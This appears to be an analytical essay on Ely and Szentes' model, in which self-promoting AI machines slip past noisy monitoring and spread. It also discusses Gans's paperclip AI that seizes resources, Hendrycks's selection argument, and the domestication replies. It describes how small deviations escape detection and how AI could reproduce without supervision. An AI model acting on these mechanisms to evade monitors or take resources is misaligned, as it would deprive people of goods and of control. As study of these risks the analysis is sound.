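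Repeated errors are a more general problem for tests of this kind. Chassang considers a single small invasion a suitable test of whether a population can repel that invasion, but a poor guide to the long run when populations are finite and mutations keep occurring. A population may repel every small group of mutants and still be taken over if a rare series of mutations makes the mutants common enough.

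In the zero-consumption equilibrium, one of two stable outcomes in Ely and Szentes' model, the share of efficient machines stays constant on average, so in a finite population they could become common by chance. Firms might then be able to make goods again by running fewer machines with more electricity each. But if buyers still could not observe the software, self-promoting machines would regain their advantage as soon as machines received the extra electricity.

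With perfect transparency, repeated errors cause a different problem. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, so there are no spares to replace faulty copies. If one copy in a thousand were faulty and its owner switched it off, the stock of working machines would shrink by 0.1 per cent per generation and halve in about 700 generations. Machines would need an h of about 1.001 to keep the stock constant, but the prices in the theorem's example would make such machines worthless.

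## Why nearly perfect monitoring still fails in the model

Ely and Szentes consider the most relevant case in practice to be one between total ignorance of the software and perfect knowledge of it. People may be unable to predict what a machine will do even when they have its code, but they can observe roughly how it performed after it has run, and market prices can then depend on that record. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model, such a record is significantly less effective than full transparency, however small its errors are.

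### What buyers see and what they pay

Before buying a machine, the buyer sees a public signal about the seller, which is the number of machines the seller's machine made plus a random error between −a and a. A smaller a means better monitoring. If a = 0.1 and the seller's machine made one copy, the signal falls between 0.9 and 1.1. The buyer therefore learns about a machine from its parent, whose software it has inherited.

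In equilibrium every firm runs the same software and each machine makes one copy, so any signal from 1 − a to 1 + a could come from an ordinary machine. Buyers have no reason to treat a signal of 1.09 differently from a signal of 1. All machines with signals in this range sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity. Signals outside the range never occur in equilibrium, so the price of a machine with such a signal depends on what buyers would believe about it. Ely and Szentes place no restriction on those beliefs. The two possible outcomes are the efficient equilibrium and the one with zero consumption, the same as when nobody can observe the software.

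This kind of monitoring catches large errors. With a = 0.1, a machine with h = 2 makes two copies in the efficient equilibrium of the worked economy, so its signal is at least 1.9 and buyers can see that something is wrong. But a machine with h = 1.01 nearly always generates a signal in the normal range. The first machine with an error always has a normal signal, because its parent was efficient.

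### A lower bound on the growth factor

Noisy signals make a mutated machine's growth factor hard to calculate. Descendants with normal signals get the usual electricity, but those with suspicious signals may get less, which affects how many copies they make. Ely and Szentes avoid this problem by counting only the copies with normal signals, as if buyers destroyed all the others. If the machine's line grows even in this worst case, it must grow under any milder treatment.

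In the model, people decide based on prices how much electricity to give a machine, and they may keep running one that looks suspicious. Tyler Cowen, in his post on Marginal Revolution, understood the only human strategy to be "destroy the mutant machine, if detected", but that describes the worst case used in the proof.

Let G(x) be the probability that the error is x or less. A machine that makes h copies has a normal signal if h plus the error is at most 1 + a, which happens with probability G(1 + a − h). Its growth factor is therefore at least

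h × G(1 + a − h),

provided that it has enough electricity to make all h copies. This lower bound equals 1 when h = 1. Whether a slightly self-promoting machine can invade depends on whether the bound rises or falls as h increases from there. Its slope is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the error, which measures how likely errors close to a given value are. G(1 + a − h) is the gain from making more copies, and h × g(1 + a − h) is the loss from a higher risk of detection. As h approaches 1, the gain approaches G(a), which is 1 because the error is never larger than a. The loss approaches g(a), the density at the very edge of the range. If the density fades continuously to zero at the edge, the loss approaches zero and the slope approaches 1. Some machine with h slightly above 1 must then have a growth factor above 1, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

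Triangular noise, for example, has a density that is highest at an error of zero and falls in a straight line to zero at −a and a. Buyers detect a machine with h = 1 + m, where m is no larger than a, only if the error is within m of its maximum. The region under the density for those errors is a triangle with base m and height m/a², so the probability of detection is its area, m²/(2a²). Halving m halves the extra copies but cuts the probability of detection to a quarter.

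The following illustration uses triangular noise with a = 0.1. The numbers are not from the paper.

| h | Extra copies | Probability of detection | Lower bound on growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1.005 | 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.0037 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

If buyers destroyed every machine with an abnormal signal, machines with h = 1.02 or more would die out. Those with h = 1.01 would still spread, because they make 1 per cent more copies and lose only half a per cent of them. Better monitoring would stop them too, but machines with even smaller errors would still spread.

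### Why the zero-consumption equilibrium is stable

When monitoring is imperfect, machines make only machines in the unique evolutionarily stable equilibrium (Theorem 3, the paper's main result). The slope calculation rules out the efficient equilibrium. The other equilibrium is stable because no machine gets enough electricity to make more than one copy, which is also why it is stable when nobody can observe the software.

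Even if a is tiny, monitoring in the model can't identify self-promoting machines, because it measures how many copies a machine made, and every machine with h of 1 or more makes exactly one. An efficient machine therefore looks the same as one that would turn any amount of electricity into copies.

Buyers might recognise a machine with h well below 1. If h = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the signal is at most 0.6. Electricity is free in this equilibrium, so a firm that recognised the machine could give it a lot of electricity and get almost 3.5 units of goods from it. But the machine would leave only half a copy of itself, so its line would halve every generation. People could enjoy the goods for a while, but the economy would not change permanently.

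### How fast the spread must be

The theorem implies a sharp break between perfect and imperfect monitoring. When a is exactly zero, some prices keep the efficient equilibrium stable, but when a is positive, however small, no prices can, as long as the noise fades to zero at its edge. The speed of the spread does not jump between the two cases.

With triangular noise, the lower bound on the growth factor is (1 + m) × (1 − m²/(2a²)). It is highest when m = (√(1 + 6a²) − 1)/3, which is close to a² when a is small. A machine with this m makes about a² extra copies and loses about half of that gain to detection, so its growth factor is at least about 1 + a²/2. The table shows how long this machine would take to multiply a thousandfold if it grew only at its lower bound. A group that started at 0.001 units would then equal the efficient machines in number, assuming that prices did not change along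 the way.

| Largest error (a) | h with the highest bound | Lower bound on growth factor | Generations to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.038 | 1.019 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 1.0099 | 1.005 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 1.0025 | 1.0012 | 5,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.00005 | 138,000 |

Making the monitoring ten times as precise slows the guaranteed spread by a factor of about a hundred. At five years per generation, a thousandfold increase would take about 7,000 years with a = 0.1 and 690,000 years with a = 0.01. Over 690,000 years, the instability might never matter in practice. With a generation of one month, the increase would take about 117 years and 11,500 years, respectively.

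The square relationship is specific to triangular noise. If the density decreases more gradually near the edge, larger errors can escape detection, and the guaranteed speed falls less steeply as monitoring improves.

These are all lower bounds on speed, and the true speed could be much higher. The bound equals the true growth factor only if no firm ever runs a machine with an abnormal signal, and firms may have good reason to run one. Suppose ordinary machines and electricity each cost 1 per unit, and a buyer correctly recognises a machine with h = 1.01. With 1 unit of electricity, it will make 0.99 units of goods and 1.01 copies. On average, 99.5 per cent of those copies will have normal signals and sell for 1 each. Even if the rest are worthless, the output is worth about 1.995, so after paying for electricity the buyer could afford to pay about 0.995 for the machine.

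This is the main difference from the transparent economy, where a machine with h = 1.01 could be worthless because all its copies were recognisable too. When monitoring is noisy, most of its copies are mistaken for ordinary machines, so the machine itself is worth nearly as much as an ordinary one. Buyers would leave it idle if they wrongly thought it was much worse, or if ordinary machines were almost worthless, which in this example means priced below about 0.01.

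If firms ran every machine regardless of its signal, the growth factor would be h, the same as when nobody can observe the software.

### Noise with a sharp edge

Besides small errors, the proof requires the density at the edge of the noise to be below 1, because the slope of the bound at h = 1 is 1 − g(a). Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous and conclude that it approaches zero at the edge. This follows only if the density is continuous over all real numbers, which rules out a density that is continuous between −a and a but drops suddenly to zero at the ends.

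Uniform noise, in which every error between −a and a is equally likely, has such a drop. Its density is 1/(2a) throughout that range, so a machine with h = 1 + m is detected with probability m/(2a). Both this probability and the number of extra copies rise in proportion to m. With a = 0.1, a machine with h = 1.01 makes 1 per cent more copies but has a 5 per cent chance of detection, so its lower bound is about 0.96. For any a of one half or less, the bound is below 1 for every self-promoting machine, and the argument fails.

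A bound below 1 doesn't prove that the efficient equilibrium is stable, since mutated machines may grow faster than the bound, but the equilibrium is stable in at least one case. Machines can have any price in the efficient equilibrium, including zero. If the price is zero, copies earn nothing, so a firm runs a machine only if the goods it makes are worth at least as much as its electricity. If the signal is above 1 + a, h must be above 1, so the machine would make less than 1 unit of goods from electricity that costs 1, and firms would leave it idle. The lower bound is then the true growth factor, and with uniform noise and a = 0.1 every self-promoting machine dies out. The worked economy therefore has a stable efficient equilibrium with imperfect monitoring, so the theorem itself, not just this proof, depends on how the noise behaves at its edge.

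With uniform noise, monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be above a threshold. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds a threshold in a different model, where natural selection favours no alignment if targeting accuracy is below a minimum.

Even a small drop at the edge can matter when monitoring is very precise. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations, so the density at the edge is tiny compared with its peak. With a = 0.1, the edge density is about 0.13, so the slope is positive and small errors can spread. With a = 0.01, the same shape is ten times as narrow and ten times as high, which raises the edge density to about 1.33. The slope is then negative and the proof no longer works.

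It is hard to say which kind of noise is more realistic. When errors come from many small independent sources, larger errors tend to become gradually rarer, which favours the theorem. But if a record rounds the number of copies, or an inspector guarantees a maximum error, the errors could stop abruptly at a fixed size. The December 2025 version that Pinter lists may state the condition differently.

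### Buyers who never suspect a mutation

The theorem also depends on buyers assigning zero probability to mutated machines. Since they believe every machine is efficient, they treat even an extremely unlikely signal as bad luck if it falls in the normal range. This matters most when the errors have no upper limit, which the model allows. Any signal could then come from an efficient machine, so buyers never detect a mutated one and the lower bound is h.

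Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.001. A machine with h = 2 generates signals close to 2, about a thousand standard deviations above the average for an efficient machine. Buyers in the model would still treat its copies as efficient and give them the usual electricity, so the number of these machines would double every generation, as if there were no monitoring. A buyer who gave mutations even a tiny probability would instead conclude that the machine was almost certainly faulty.

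Zero probability is a reasonable approximation when mutated machines are vanishingly rare, as in the stability test, but less so if errors keep occurring and some share of the machines on sale is always faulty. Chassang allows for ongoing mutation, but his agents observe each other's types when they trade, so he does not need to model how buyers interpret noisy signals. There seems to be no published reply to Ely and Szentes on either the edge of the noise or buyers' beliefs.

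If a constant share of machines were faulty, buyers could use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a machine is faulty from how common faults are and how likely each kind of machine is to produce the observed signal. Suppose 1 per cent of the machines on sale have h = 1.01 and the rest are efficient, with triangular noise and a = 0.1. A signal of 1.05 raises the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent. At 1.09 the probability is 2 per cent, at 1.099 it is 10 per cent and at 1.0999 it is about half. Buyers therefore have strong reason to suspect a fault only when the signal is very close to or above 1.1, the upper limit for an efficient machine, and few machines produce such signals.

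Suspicion would stop the spread only if it also changed how much electricity firms give the machine. If machines cost 1 whatever their signals, an owner breaks even with either type and has no reason to care which it is. If machines usually cost 0.5, a machine with h = 1.01 is worth about 0.495. A 10 per cent chance of a fault would reduce the price by about 0.0005, and the buyer would still run the machine at full power. Prices would be more accurate, but self-promoting machines would spread almost as before.

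Bayes' rule could make a large difference if machines were so plentiful that their price was close to zero and firms could leave the surplus idle. Copies would then be worth almost nothing, so a firm would choose the machines it expected to make the most goods. As long as some machines were always faulty, those with the highest signals would be slightly worse on average, so firms would leave them idle first.

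Suppose that nearly all machines have h = 1.005 and firms leave idle any machine with a signal above 1.095. With the same triangular noise, half a per cent of the machines have signals above this cutoff, and leaving them idle offsets the extra copies and keeps the stock constant. A machine with h = 1.015 makes 1 per cent more copies than the others, but 2 per cent of its copies have signals above the cutoff, so its growth factor is about 0.995, and that of an efficient machine is about 0.999. No other version can outgrow the machines with h = 1.005, and people can still consume about 0.995 units, half a per cent less than the maximum. With a = 0.01 and a suitable cutoff, the loss would be about 0.005 per cent.

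Better monitoring would then bring the economy steadily closer to efficiency. This calculation covers only the economy in the worked example, and it doesn't show that the market would settle on the right cutoff. Firms would also have only a slight financial reason to choose machines by their signals, and none if they believed that no machines were faulty. In that case, they might leave surplus machines idle at random, and the versions that made more copies would spread again.

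## Which assumptions the result depends on

The calculations so far varied only what buyers know. The result also depends on how machines copy themselves, who owns them and who controls their electricity. Some of these assumptions matter little, but others are necessary for self-promoting machines to spread.

### Rising costs

Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to the model in his October 2023 post on Marginal Revolution. One was to drop constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing.

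Ely and Szentes assume constant returns only when hardware and electricity increase together, so extra machines already add less and less output when electricity is fixed. Steeper costs would lower the largest stock of machines the economy could sustain but would not protect the efficient equilibrium. Whenever people consume anything, the average machine produces more than it takes to replace it, and a self-promoting machine can turn some of that surplus into extra copies.

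Each copy could also take more output as a machine makes more of them. Suppose, for example, that making h copies takes h² units of output instead of h. A machine with h = 1.1 then uses 1.21 of its 2 units on copies and makes 0.79 units of goods, instead of 0.9. People lose more, but if buyers cannot recognise the machine, it still makes 1.1 copies and spreads as fast as before. This rules out large errors, because 2 units of output are now enough for at most 1.41 copies, but the theorem needs only small errors.

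A hard limit of one copy per machine would work, though it would leave no spares to replace broken machines. Requiring whole numbers of copies might also help. Ely and Szentes let a machine make 1.01 copies, but a single robot could only average that by making one extra robot every hundred generations or so. With monitoring errors of at most 0.1, buyers would notice a machine that made two copies. If they destroyed both, a hundred such machines would leave only 99 copies, and the line would shrink. Ely and Szentes could reply that their unit of hardware can be any size, so a factory with a hundred robots can build 101 without standing out.

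### Contracts with machines and with their owners

Cowen also proposed a wider range of principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for results when the principal cannot watch the work. He thought an optimal contract should be available if machines are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average reward.

The machines in the model can't respond to a contract. A machine with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 copies whatever anyone offers it. Chassang calls the agents in his own model mechanical for the same reason. Future punishments do not deter those agents, so bad principles disappear only if selection removes them.

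Even if machines did respond to rewards, the result could still hold, because the efficient equilibrium has to withstand every possible mutation, including one that makes a machine ignore its rewards. This is probably the best reply open to Ely and Szentes. A reward contract would also be difficult to write. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares the rewards designers give AI to contracts that inevitably leave things out, so a system that optimises well may still optimise the wrong thing. Pinter's AI agents do respond to prices, but his basic model assumes that owners cannot change an agent's reward rule.

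A contract with the machine's owner looks more promising. The following example does not come from the paper. Suppose that owners can count their own copies exactly and scrap any they don't want to sell, while an inspector's count of the copies sold is noisy, and is too high as often as it is too low. The owner pays a fee of twice the price of a machine for every copy the inspector counts above one. When an owner sells one copy, selling slightly more would increase the fee only half the time, so on average the extra fee would equal the extra revenue. Beyond one copy, the fee applies more than half the time, so selling more loses money. Selling one copy is therefore the most profitable choice, even though the inspector's count is never exact.

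An owner whose machine has h = 1.01 would then scrap the extra hundredth of a copy, and the line would stop growing. But the incentive is weak. With triangular noise and a largest error of 0.1, scrapping the surplus saves the owner only about a thousandth of the price of a machine, so a small disposal cost would cancel the saving. The fee would also leave the faulty software in place, and later errors could add to it.

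### Mutants that compete with other machines

Cowen's remaining suggestion was to consider mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. He thought this might follow if different machines needed different inputs.

In the worked economy, self-promoting machines already take electricity from efficient ones, which still replace themselves but make fewer goods. If a mutant could also overwrite the software on other machines, the number of efficient machines would fall and people would lose their goods sooner. Competition between machines would benefit people only if it held back machines that make no goods, which it is not guaranteed to do.

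The damage could still be limited if machines need different inputs. Suppose the economy in the worked example has two kinds of machines, and each kind can run on only its own half of the electricity and build only more of its own kind. Each half then has 0.5 units of machines and provides 0.5 units of goods. A self-promoting machine in one half can reduce consumption there to zero, but people keep the other 0.5 units until an error appears in that half as well.

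Machines' need for inputs from one another offers a different kind of protection. In Chassang's model, a barley farmer and a hops farmer must trade to make beer, so agents that share with people can refuse to trade with selfish ones. But he assumes that each agent can observe the other's type before trading, and buyers in Ely and Szentes' economy lack that information.

### Inheritance and master copies

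The result depends far more on inheritance than on constant returns. Inheritance is one of the conditions for natural selection that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Without it, a machine could make too many copies, but the copies would not inherit its tendency to do so.

Software makes this condition easy to break, at least in principle. Firms could wipe each new machine, install the efficient software from a master copy, and check that the installed file matches the master. This check doesn't require understanding the code, so Ely and Szentes' buyers could tell whether a machine's software is identical to a version with a long, good record even if they can't predict the machine's behaviour.

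Suppose that one new machine in a thousand has h = 2 because of a copying error. If machines inherit the error, the number of faulty machines doubles every generation. If every new machine gets the master copy instead, the error lasts one generation and the faulty share stays at 0.1 per cent. The faulty machines still build a few too many machines, so owners would have to retire the surplus. They could choose which machines to retire at random, because the surplus machines run the right software.

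The master copy could be faulty, in which case every machine would make the same mistake at once, without the error having to spread. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises a similar concern that when firms all use copies of one AI agent, its errors do not average out across the economy. But a shared error would be easier to measure. With triangular noise and a largest error of 0.1, the typical error in one machine's record is about 0.04. The average over a million identical machines would typically be off by only 0.00004, so people could tell that a master copy had an h of 1.001 and replace it everywhere.

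Ely and Szentes have a stronger reply in their looser example of reproduction, the use of AI to train AI. A new model is supposed to differ from the old one, so comparing their files cannot verify the new one. If the old model generates training data or grades the new model's answers, its tendencies could pass to the new model even if no code is copied. A master copy would prevent errors from accumulating among copies of the same release, but not across successive releases. Whether people's choices among the releases amount to deliberate breeding is a separate question.

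Traits could also spread without going through the master copy. Chassang compares AI agents to bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria on small rings of DNA. Agents could similarly pick up strategies from text, code or files that other agents leave behind. To stop this, owners would have to reset an agent's notes and shared files as well as its software.

### Pedigree records

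The model's noisy signals are public, so buyers could in principle record them, along with which machine built which. All descendants of a mutated machine share its software, so the average of their signals would become more precise as records accumulated.

Suppose again that the noise is triangular with a largest error of 0.1, and that buyers flag a family when its average signal is six standard deviations above 1. This strict standard would keep false alarms rare even among millions of families. Buyers would need about 600 signals to flag machines with h = 1.01, and about 60,000 to flag those with h = 1.001.

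The result depends heavily on whose signals count. Most machines in this economy have no siblings, since each makes about one copy. If buyers looked only at a machine's direct ancestors, collecting 600 signals would take 600 generations, in which time one machine with h = 1.01 could have become about 390. For h = 1.001, collecting enough signals would take 60,000 generations, long enough for the machines to take over any economy. The smallest errors would therefore escape, as they do with a single signal.

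If buyers pooled the signals of the whole family, including cousins, they would catch both errors much earlier.

| h | Signals needed | Generations until the family has enough | Size of the family by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 600 | 196 | 7 machines |
| 1.001 | 60,000 | 4,100 | 61 machines |

A family of 7 machines that each make 0.01 extra copies reduces the goods people get by 0.07 of what one efficient machine makes in a generation. The reduction is about the same for the family of 61, because its members make smaller errors. Smaller errors take longer to detect, but by this measure they don't do more damage in the meantime.

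When monitoring is noisy, a recognised mutant stays valuable mainly because nearly all its copies can pass as ordinary machines. Pedigrees would also remove this source of value, because every copy would carry the family record. A flagged machine could then become worthless, as in the economy with perfect transparency. The record would help only buyers who already thought mutations were possible. Ely and Szentes could fairly say that this confirms the importance of transparency, since pooling signals brings the economy closer to it.

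Keeping such records might be hard. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, AI agents do not yet have the identity and registration systems that people and companies have, and might erase or falsify their records where safeguards are weak. The chapter cites Pei's work, in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives. Pooling signals also assumes that their errors are independent. If one inspector undercounts every machine in a family by 0.01, more signals from that inspector will not correct the mistake.

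### One owner instead of many

Competing firms can sell their surplus machines, but a single owner who had all the machines and consumed all the goods would have nobody to sell surplus machines to. This owner would bear the whole loss if the stock of machines grew too large, and so would have a strong reason to prevent it.

However, a reason to limit the number of machines does not help much if the owner cannot tell which ones to scrap. Suppose that 0.001 units of self-promoting machines (h = 2) appear, and each generation the owner scraps machines at random to keep the stock at 1. Random scrapping does not change the proportions, so the self-promoting machines still double relative to the efficient ones each generation. After ten generations they make up about half of the stock and consumption is 0.49, the same as in the earlier illustration, where nobody scrapped anything.

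A single owner would have a reason to pay for information. If checking every copy against a master cost 0.01 units per generation, the owner would pay 0.01 to keep the other 0.99. If buyers could not tell which copies had been checked, a competing firm that paid for the same check would sell its copies at the same price as its rivals and earn 0.01 less than they did. A rule requiring all firms to check their copies could solve this problem without a single owner, if it were enforced.

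Single ownership may not be far-fetched. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that AI could lower the costs of coordinating large companies, which could lead to fewer, bigger ones. But a company that sells to the public could also hold back goods to raise its prices. The example avoids this by letting the owner consume everything. Concentration would also weaken the protection Chassang studies, because agents can refuse to trade with selfish partners only if production remains largely decentralised. The result also requires the owner to be a person or an organisation that answers to people. When Pinter puts many firms under one AI controller, the diversion of computing capacity can rise or fall.

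### Control of electricity

Without people's control of electricity, Ely and Szentes' pessimistic results would be no easier to escape, and their optimistic result would fail.

Perfect transparency protects people only because owners leave self-promoting machines idle. A machine with h = 1.1 that could obtain 1 unit of electricity for itself would make 1.1 copies even if everyone knew it was self-promoting and nobody would pay for it. Prices work through owners' decisions, so they have no effect on a machine that can get electricity without its owner.

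AI's dependence on people is not much protection on its own either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that a line of AI systems may need human resources to reproduce yet gain no advantage from serving people. The machines in Ely and Szentes' equilibrium with zero consumption are in this position, since they run entirely on electricity that people own. *The Selfish Machine* doubts that selection by foresighted people would favour selfish AI, but it regards autonomous reproduction without human supervision as a grave danger.

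### An AI that declines to build a stronger one

Ely and Szentes mention one argument that AI might restrain itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks whether an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would create another AI to help it seize resources.

The setting is a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong can take whatever the weak own. People differ in strength from 0 to 1. If the AI is stronger than all of them and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Gans then makes strength something that the AI has to acquire. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and it lets the AI take the resources of everyone weaker than y. If f(s) is the amount owned by people of strength s, the AI chooses y to maximise its net gain,

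∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

The AI takes everything if, at every level of strength s, the next person has more resources than the AI must use to become strong enough to take them, that is, if f(s) > c′(s) for all s. If the resources needed for each additional unit of strength rise at least as fast as people's resources do, it is enough for this condition to hold for the strongest person. The AI starts with nothing, so the first step must require no resources, and each conquest must provide enough for the next.

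In an example that is not from the paper, everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. If c(y) = y²/4, the AI takes everything and uses a quarter of it to become strong. If c(y) = y², the AI stops at y = 0.5, because robbing anyone stronger would take more resources than that person owns.

Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has a control problem of its own, which Gans defines by three conditions:

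- The new AI has different interests from the AI that switches it on.
- It wants more resources than those held by agents no stronger than its creator.
- It is more powerful than its creator.

If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would take its resources, and the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. It would make at least some if it refrained, so it refrains. It can still employ a research AI, which has no power to take anything and would also decline to create a power-seeking AI. The paperclip AI therefore has to get its resources through voluntary trade, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

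Gans discusses two ways around this conclusion. The paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain its job was finished and might keep gathering power in case someone needed it. The more serious possibility is an AI that can improve itself while keeping its original goals. It would not need a separate specialist, so it would have no reason to hold back. Gans leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

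Ely and Szentes' machines are closer to this exception than to the AI that refrains. Each machine passes its program to its copies, so there is no conflict of interest between them apart from occasional errors, and the copies are no stronger than the original. Even if an error made a copy different, the original would have nothing to lose, because each machine lasts only one generation. A machine also can't choose how many copies to make, because its software fixes the number in advance.

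Foresight alone would not make Gans's argument apply to these machines. Gans considers one AI deciding whether to create a rival, whereas Ely and Szentes consider a large population. If most machines declined to make extra copies but a few did not, the few would become more common, provided that buyers could not tell them apart. For restraint to last, every machine would have to have it and pass it on without copying errors, or someone would have to be able to recognise the machines that lacked it.

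## Whether AI development selects for self-propagation

In Ely and Szentes' model, a machine's own software decides how many copies it makes. Today, companies mostly control how AI systems spread. They train a system, run as many copies as they have use for, and later replace it with a new one. If people decide which AI spreads, selection might favour AI that serves them over AI that promotes itself.

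### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, whose 2023 essay prompted Tyler Cowen to ask for a formal model, expects natural selection to work against people. He argues that it tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He thinks natural selection will act on AI because AI meets Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it. As *The Selfish Machine* summarises them, there will be many different AI systems, some will be fitter than others, and later systems will keep and copy some features of earlier ones. Competition weakens people's control over which features survive. Companies that hand decisions to AI save money, so those that insist on checking every decision fall behind. An agent that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law also has more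 options than one that never breaks it.

The claim about selfishness comes from biology. Male lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Altruism evolves under special conditions, such as when animals help their relatives or can expect favours in return. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold between people and far more capable AI systems, since such systems might eventually not need people's help.

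Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish, even if its customers are delighted with it. Ely and Szentes' self-promotion is narrower, because the extra copies must leave people with less to consume. So even if Hendrycks is right about selfishness, it does not follow that machines with h above 1 will spread.

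He also expects AI to evolve quickly, since a generation of software could take minutes. At ten minutes per generation, machines with h = 1.1 in the worked economy would match the efficient ones in number after about half a day. But the machines with h = 1.1 also have to build new hardware each generation, which takes much longer than copying a file.

### Breeding and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would necessarily make it selfish. The conditions are minimal, and a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations by features such as how accurately their members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and whether success depends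 on an individual's own traits or on luck.

On this view, AI development looks only partly Darwinian. Engineers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, which mixes the lines of descent, and a new version may differ from the old one in many ways at once. Most importantly, designers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich also ask where the variation in AI would come from, because Hendrycks does not clarify whether he means copying errors or deliberate changes.

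Ely and Szentes' machines are at the Darwinian end of this range. Each has one parent and copies it almost exactly, and a small increase in h slightly raises the growth factor. Real AI development differs from this, but only some of the differences matter for the result. A large, planned change that happened to raise h would spread just as well as a small copying error. Foresight matters more, because designers who noticed the higher h could discard the new version.

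Boudry and Friederich compare this kind of selection to the domestication of animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs as an example. Owners usually put down a dog that attacks people, or at least do not let it breed, so dogs have evolved to suit their owners. Pit bulls are aggressive towards other animals because some breeders wanted them to be. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them roam unsupervised. An animal that escapes and regains its autonomy is feral. Boudry and Friederich therefore see a grave danger only if AI comes to reproduce without human supervision.

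The machines in Ely and Szentes' economy never go feral, however. Their owners feed them but do not decide how many offspring they have, so they are more like house cats than pedigree dogs. Breeders can also only select against a trait if they can recognise it and have a reason to avoid it. A dog that bites someone gives its owner both the evidence and the reason, but a machine's owner may neither notice slight self-promotion nor be troubled by it. Domestication is a good reply to the inference that evolved AI must be aggressive, but it does not rule out a harmful trait that buyers overlook.

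### Behaviour and motive

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could want to spread. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". In evolved creatures, goals are lasting drives that persist across situations, together with an impulse to preserve themselves, while in computer programs they are narrow targets that people set for a particular task. A language model that nobody prompts will stay idle indefinitely.

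In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things, unlike language models, must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal substitutes for selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it kills them. Language models produce things for others and get their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone.

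Even if this is correct, selection acts on the effects of an AI's behaviour, and motives matter only if they change those effects. An AI's behaviour can increase its spread without any motive to spread, as a self-promoting machine's does. An AI that wanted to spread would not become more common if it never obtained more resources as a result.

Boudry calls a moth's wing pattern deceptive if it fools predators, even though the moth has no idea what it is doing, because the genes for the pattern become more common when it works. He thinks a deployed language model is different because its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

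Whether AI development selects for self-propagation depends on how companies develop AI, so the answer could change even if AI's goals did not. Suppose a company trained each new model on the previous model's highest-rated answers. If users rated flattering answers more highly, the next model would learn to flatter more. The old model's behaviour would have influenced its successor, although neither model had a goal of reproducing itself.

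### Evolvable AI and its two scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, takes the possibility of AI evolution more seriously than Boudry does. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

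One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Inside a sealed environment, it has produced parasites, parasites that live on other parasites, and evolutionary arms races. Evolvable AI could change faster than such programs because, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful chance mutations.

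In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers the paper's objections to comparing AI development with domestication. One objection is that farmers select for traits that don't affect how easy animals are to control, such as coat colour or the taste of their milk, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

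The chess example is good evidence that skill alone does not make a system resist control. But a chess program's score depends on the rules of the game, and the program cannot improve it by impressing the people running the tournament. The example may not apply to an AI whose evaluators talk to it and read its own account of its work.

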